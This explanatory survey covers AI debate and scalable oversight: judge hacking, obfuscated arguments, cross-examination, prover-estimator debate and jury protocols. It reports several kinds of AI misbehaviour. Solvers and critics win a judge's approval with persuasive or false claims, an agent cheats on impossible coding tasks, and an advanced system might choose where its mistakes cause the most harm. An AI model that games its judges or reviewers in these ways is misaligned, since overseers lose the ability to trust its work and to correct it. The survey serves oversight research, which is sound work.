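The researchers were looking for judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. They tracked it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance). The judge in the example at the start accepts 90% of right answers. If the share of wrong answers that judge accepts rises from 20% to 60%, the coefficient falls from 0.69 to 0.35.

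In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily during training. The solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text aimed at influencing the judge. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained near that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and this upper limit.

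The 2-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they cannot know when to stop baseline training. Debate training also took longer to reach its peak.

These benefits depended on restricting the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer text. The researchers then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of between 50 and 150 words. They warn that debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. A word limit also has a drawback, since a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

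Telling the critic to be honest made little difference. In one version, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later, and it ended up behaving much like a critic told to attack. When they made the judge weaker, the critic relied heavily on false claims, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply helped the weaker judge but not the standard one.

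In another test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. This critic improved only slowly. A critic trained just to recognise correct solutions did learn to recognise them, so the harder part was evidently persuading this judge.

The experiment cannot show whether debate training would protect human judges. People may not have the same weaknesses as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, although rhetoric has swayed them in experimental debates whose writers were told to use it. People also change during a long project, as they learn to recognise tricks or grow tired. Mathematics problems have definite answers, so a critic can often point to a specific false step. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect on subjective questions.

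### Will reviewers miss the mistakes that matter?

Bowkis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. If human approval shapes the agents' training, it will remove the kinds of mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain will mostly be the kinds reviewers miss.

Training can leave a higher share of mistakes that reviewers miss, even if it creates no new ones. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training removes 90% of those 80 and none of the other 20. The reports are now much better overall, with 28 mistakes, but reviewers catch only 8 of them, or 29%. A developer who still believed that reviewers catch 80% would see 8 mistakes and conclude that reviewers had missed about 2, when they had missed 20.

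A stronger form of the argument is that training also makes undetected mistakes more common. This requires the agent to find convincing errors more easily than correct answers. The baseline in the mathematics experiment shows this happening with an AI judge. The main experiment with human judges, by Wen and colleagues, is disputed. Bowkis and colleagues give examples of serious errors by agents, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

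Another premise is that human judgement is systematically wrong about important parts of the research. This is plausible for questions such as how much ten related experiments prove together, where reviewers can easily count the same evidence several times, but less so for whether an experiment's code runs. Developers could also reduce the pressure to please reviewers by training agents mainly on tasks with checkable answers, but they would then have to hope that the agents' skill carried over to questions nobody can check.

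The final reviewers must also miss the same mistakes as the people whose verdicts trained the agent. Reviewers with different expertise or better tools would catch some of the remaining mistakes, unless developers then trained the agent on their verdicts too. Bowkis and colleagues add that all reviewers may share some biases.

Human researchers also try to satisfy referees and funders, so their published mistakes have passed through a similar filter. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that the pressure on AI agents is greater. Most sciences can correct mistakes through later experiments, but an overconfident safety assessment might lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

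Deliberately planted mistakes may be a poor way to measure how much reviewers miss, because training has not selected those mistakes for winning approval. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automated detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model built to write them, but did little better than chance on programs from the model Wen and colleagues trained. Their training method is disputed, but the result is a reason to test reviewers on mistakes that arise during training.

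Bowkis and colleagues propose testing reviewers with research projects that finished too recently for the agent to have learned their results. Experimenters would know the results, but reviewers could assess the agent's attempts without them. Repeating the test at several points in training would show whether reviewers catch a smaller share of the agent's mistakes as its approval rating rises, and whether the number they miss goes up or down.

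## Can an oversight protocol be designed to withstand human error?

Training a model to win judges' approval tends to favor outputs that they approve by mistake, and even well-chosen judges make some mistakes. Protocol designers therefore look for rules that reduce the damage from these mistakes. For example, a protocol might let one debater hold the other to an earlier statement, or accept a conclusion only if it would be the same even if several verdicts were wrong.

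### Holding a debater to one meaning

*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on experiments at OpenAI, describes debates about short but confusing physics questions, in which one person defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. Judges hired online did poorly, partly because they were inattentive, so the team screened them. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who could have solved the problems without a debate.

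In free discussion, the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer the judge away from weak points. The team responded with recursive debate, in which the debaters support a claim with smaller claims, choose one to dispute, and repeat until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle. But the judge then rules on a small piece of the argument, and the dishonest debater can change what a word means from one piece to the next.

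Suppose a debater says that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this with two smaller claims, that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and that two lie between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each list looks right on its own, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

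Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. Developers save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy isn't told which smaller claim is in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer to fit that claim. The opponent asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the two ranges overlap and the totals don't add up to five separate primes. If it doesn't, the second claim is false, because 7 is the only prime left. If the copy contradicts the debater, the opponent can show the judge both answers.

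Because a human debater cannot be copied, Barnes and Christiano suggest cross-examining a teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed statement. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean. The evidence that cross-examination helps human judges comes from the team's own informal trials, not a controlled comparison.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

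Cross-examination works when the honest debater knows which part of the argument to question. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater can prove with a standard test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the two claims about its factors must be false. But a debater who could reliably say which one, for any X, could find the factors, which is far too hard. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, since the honest debater could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than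 factoring it. They found the obfuscated physics arguments harder to tell apart from honest ones.

They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that seems 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because its condition is true and its conclusion is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is not met. The debater can split both claims again similarly. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and an opponent choosing at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

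The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano began to write out an honest argument for one of the physics answers and had about 30 claims before they were halfway through. Among the simplest claims, the largest disagreement between the debaters was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, so a judge whose confidence was off by a few percentage points could easily pick the wrong side. Barnes and Christiano thought this level of confidence was probably too much to ask.

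The team could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question it had been studying, though it had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. This shows that the problem exists, but not how often AI debaters would exploit it.

The finding also weakened the hope that mathematical results about debate would hold in practice. If debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited time can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. But real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can then trust essentially only what the debaters have the resources to verify. An argument has to be small enough to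 search for errors, or its conclusion has to remain correct even when a few steps are wrong.

### Assuming that people are wrong somewhere

A proposal for dealing with the judge's own errors also relies on robustness. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025), Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI imagine a huge computation that would give a safe answer if run in full. It is shaped like a tree, with one large question at the top and many simple questions, answered by people, at the ends of the branches. The tree is too large to run in full, so a debate selects which branches to follow.

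Hilton and Irving describe the person who answers the simple questions as a function:

H : X → ΔY

X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For example, a person asked whether a program closes a certain file might say yes 80% of the time and no 20%. The person's errors are noise if the right answer is yes, but systematic if it is no.

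Their assumption is that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. The protocol then prepares for the worst possible arrangement of those errors. One AI debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false, under these rules:

1. Bob chooses a way of marking questions.
2. Bob may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions.
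3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any other.

If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when some argument for the statement survives any errors Bob can introduce. People's real errors can't do more damage than errors chosen by an opponent. So if people are wrong on no more than ε of the questions, Alice's victory can't result from human error.

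Alice's defeat proves much less, because she can lose even when she is right. Suppose she correctly argues that a bridge is safe. If her whole case depends on one stress calculation, Bob can win by marking the questions about it. If a load test and the record of similar bridges would each also be enough to prove her case, Bob has to mark the questions about all three. UK AISI also describes a version of the protocol that reports uncertainty when wrong answers to a fraction ε of the questions could reverse the result.

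Bob's markings might have to cover billions of questions, too many to write down. In Hilton and Irving's solution, which resembles cross-examination, the developer saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Cliff decides whether to mark each question put to a person, and is reset after each decision so that every decision starts from the same point. Cliff is also tested on a random sample of questions. If the limit is 1% and Cliff marks 30 out of 1,000, Bob is over the limit.

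This method's weakness is that Cliff must prepare for questions that have not come up yet. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Realistic debaters could protect at most against sets of errors that they can describe efficiently, such as "all questions about compound interest". Hilton and Irving are unsure how much of the result would still hold.

### Which questions does the limit apply to?

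A 1% limit on human error is meaningful only if it specifies which questions are counted. Hilton and Irving contrast the questions that people normally receive with the questions that trained debaters send them. Suppose people are wrong on 100 of 10,000 everyday questions, or 1%. A dishonest debater trained on many verdicts may learn to steer debates towards those 100. If half the questions that reach people now come from that group, people are wrong half the time, even though they are as careful as before.

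The protocol has a problem whichever set of questions the developer uses. If Bob may mark 1% of the questions that debates send, the allowance is far too small for an error rate of 50%, and Alice can win because of human error. If Bob may mark 1% of everyday questions, the allowance covers all 100 misleading ones, but it probably also covers everything the debate is about. Questions about a single bridge make up much less than 1% of what people are asked, so Bob could mark the calculation, the load test and the record of similar bridges, and Alice could never show that the bridge is safe.

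A reader of the proposal raised a similar objection about debates over whether a particular computer program ever stops. The reader argued that Bob could overwrite every answer relevant to that program while marking only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs.

Developers can at least record which questions debates send to human judges. But further training may change those questions, so an error rate measured early in training could soon be out of date.

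### Can anyone measure ε?

A more basic objection in the same discussion was that nobody can measure people's error rate on questions without known answers. Irving gave two replies, both of which appear with UK AISI's proposal.

His first reply was that people can sometimes answer more accurately with more time, more expertise or a larger team. A developer could have such a team check a random sample of ordinary verdicts. If the team found no errors in 300 verdicts, the true error rate would probably be below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce a sample with no errors only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time. But this check would miss any mistake that the team shares with ordinary judges.

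Irving's second reply was that developers could raise ε until debates stopped making useful progress on a task such as AI safety research, then lower it a little. He acknowledged that this was not a great option. This method makes the protocol as strict as is practical, but it gives no evidence of how often people are wrong. If people are wrong on 5% of questions and useful work stops when ε exceeds 2%, the developer will choose about 2%, and the guarantee won't hold.

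### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras address obfuscated arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the two repeat the process with that claim. At the end, a person judges a claim simple enough to settle directly.

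The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, all of them essential. One step is false, but neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each step a probability of 99%. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion. To defend it, the prover would have to point to a step for which 99% is clearly wrong, and it can't.

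An honest prover can lose by the same arithmetic. If all 100 steps are true, but the prover can't show that any of them should get 100% instead of 99%, the conclusion again gets only 37%. The protocol therefore relies on stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the steps have little effect on the conclusion, and a true claim that has no such argument may still lose. An argument is stable, for example, if its conclusion needs only 90 of the 100 steps to be true, because the conclusion remains almost certain when each step gets 99%.

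The scoring also has to reward accurate probabilities. Barnes and Christiano had noticed that picking a winner for each claim fails to do this. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano recommended a scoring rule under which, as with the Brier score, the honest probability earns the best score on average.

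The protocol also requires the estimator to have more computing power than the prover by a certain factor. UK AISI says it is an open problem whether a protocol could give similar guarantees with a less powerful estimator.

An early attempt to train models this way failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used long reading-comprehension questions and had a stronger AI model judge the final claims. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to expose inaccurate ones. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, and they did not become more truthful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn from this kind of training, not merely to model size. But their starting model had about a billion parameters and sometimes failed to state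 a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about more capable models. It does illustrate that training won't necessarily find the strategy a theorem identifies as best.

Even a successful version would depend on the people who judge the final claims. If they are systematically wrong about a claim, the scoring rewards the prover for agreeing with them and penalises an estimator that gave the right probability. In 2025, UK AISI suggested letting the estimator block questions that exploit human biases, which would combine prover-estimator debate with the idea behind Bob's markings, but nobody had worked out such a protocol at that point.

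### How many verdicts does a debate need?

As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument that is short enough for an AI to check can become impossibly long once every step is simple enough for a person. If each claim breaks into *q* smaller claims, and this happens *d* times in succession, the number of claims at the end is

*q*ᵈ

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) says a good protocol should avoid having people check every claim. If each claim splits into *q* = 10 smaller claims at each of *d* = 6 levels, people would have to judge a million final claims. A recursive debate follows one path through this tree, so it takes six rounds and can end with a single human verdict. If each claim were split in two instead of ten, a debate over a million final claims would still take only about 20 rounds. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues have since proposed a formal measure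 of how much human judgment a debate requires, called debate query complexity, in a 2026 paper that Carro and colleagues cite.

Using so few verdicts saves time but makes each one more important. One mistaken verdict among the million in a full check of the tree might not matter, but in a debate that ends with one verdict, a mistake can decide the result, and the debaters choose the path to the claim being judged. However, developers can use some of the saved time to have several people judge the same final claim, since even seven verdicts are far fewer than a full check requires.

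### Human error in the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. The developer must defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
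- The systems behave similarly once they are in use.
- Being correct most of the time is enough for safety.

Human error mainly threatens the second claim, because people may reward wrong answers on the final questions. Irving makes this point by asking separately whether the full computation would be safe if people answered every question in the tree, and whether training for debate produces systems that behave like that computation. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, in which case successfully training systems to behave like it is not enough.

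The fourth claim limits the sketch to systems used in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous. Suppose a system gets 100 of 10,000 answers wrong. If the mistakes fall at random among routine tasks, the developer can probably find and repair the damage. But as UK AISI points out, a sufficiently advanced system might be able to choose where it fails. It could then make one of those 100 mistakes where it would do the most harm.

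### Juries and shared blind spots

In a February 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argued that debaters can steer an argument towards whatever the judge tends to get wrong. He proposed replacing the single judge with a jury as a partial remedy. Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata then made the case in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026), which calls on other researchers to look for solutions.

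As Condorcet's theorem would suggest, the benefit of a jury depends on jurors making different mistakes. Suppose a dishonest debater could lead a debate to any of 1,000 final questions, and each juror is wrong on 100 of them. With one juror, the debater can win unfairly on 100 questions. With seven jurors whose errors are independent, a majority is wrong on only about three. If all seven are wrong on the same 100 questions, the jury protects no better than a single juror.

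An average error rate can still be misleading. In the example, the jury with independent errors is wrong on only 0.3% of the questions, but a debater that finds one of those questions can win every time. According to Carro and colleagues, the June paper argues that a jury has to withstand the worst claim a debater can reach, not just typical ones. Diversity makes such claims rarer and presumably harder to find, but doesn't rule them out.

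Carro and colleagues treat their experiment as an early test of the June paper's ideas. Their clearest evidence on diversity comes from the AI judges. In panels made up of a single model, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. But in seven-member panels of different models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Requiring three copies of the same model to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

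These results support using diverse juries and letting jurors disagree. But the mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit might not come from using different models. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels or compare diverse human juries with uniform ones. For human juries, the argument for diversity still rests mostly on theory and research outside AI debate.

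### Experiments that would test the assumptions

UK AISI has asked for human experiments on several of these ideas. One would test whether the benefit of cross-examination can be reproduced, since later experiments, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, did not use it. An experimenter could randomly assign debates to include cross-examination or not, using teammates in place of saved copies. The questions would need to include terms with more than one reasonable meaning, because cross-examination should help most with those.

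Another experiment would be to run prover-estimator debate with people in both roles. The experimenter could give provers sound arguments and arguments with a hidden flaw, matched for length, and measure how often each kind wins. Some of the sound arguments should rest on several independent lines of evidence and others on a single long chain of reasoning. If the theory is right, the single-chain arguments should lose more often even though they are sound. Human estimators may also find it hard to distinguish a probability of 96% from one of 99%, and in a long argument that difference can change the outcome.

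UK AISI also wants to know how much small changes in a protocol's inputs affect its results. An experimenter could replace "the program closes every file" with "the program leaves no file open" and see whether people's verdicts change. Suppose rewording has a 2% chance of changing each verdict, and an argument depends on 20 verdicts. The chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A harmless edit could therefore reverse the conclusion a third of the time if the argument needs all 20 verdicts, but would rarely matter if the argument still holds with a few wrong ones.

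The assumption about ε needs to be tested throughout the debaters' training. Researchers could train debaters on questions with known answers, record the final questions that people are asked to judge, and measure how often people get them wrong at each stage of training. If the error rate rose from 1% to 10%, an ε of 1% would be too low for those debates. If it stayed at 1%, the assumption would be more plausible, but people could still be wrong more often on questions that nobody can check.
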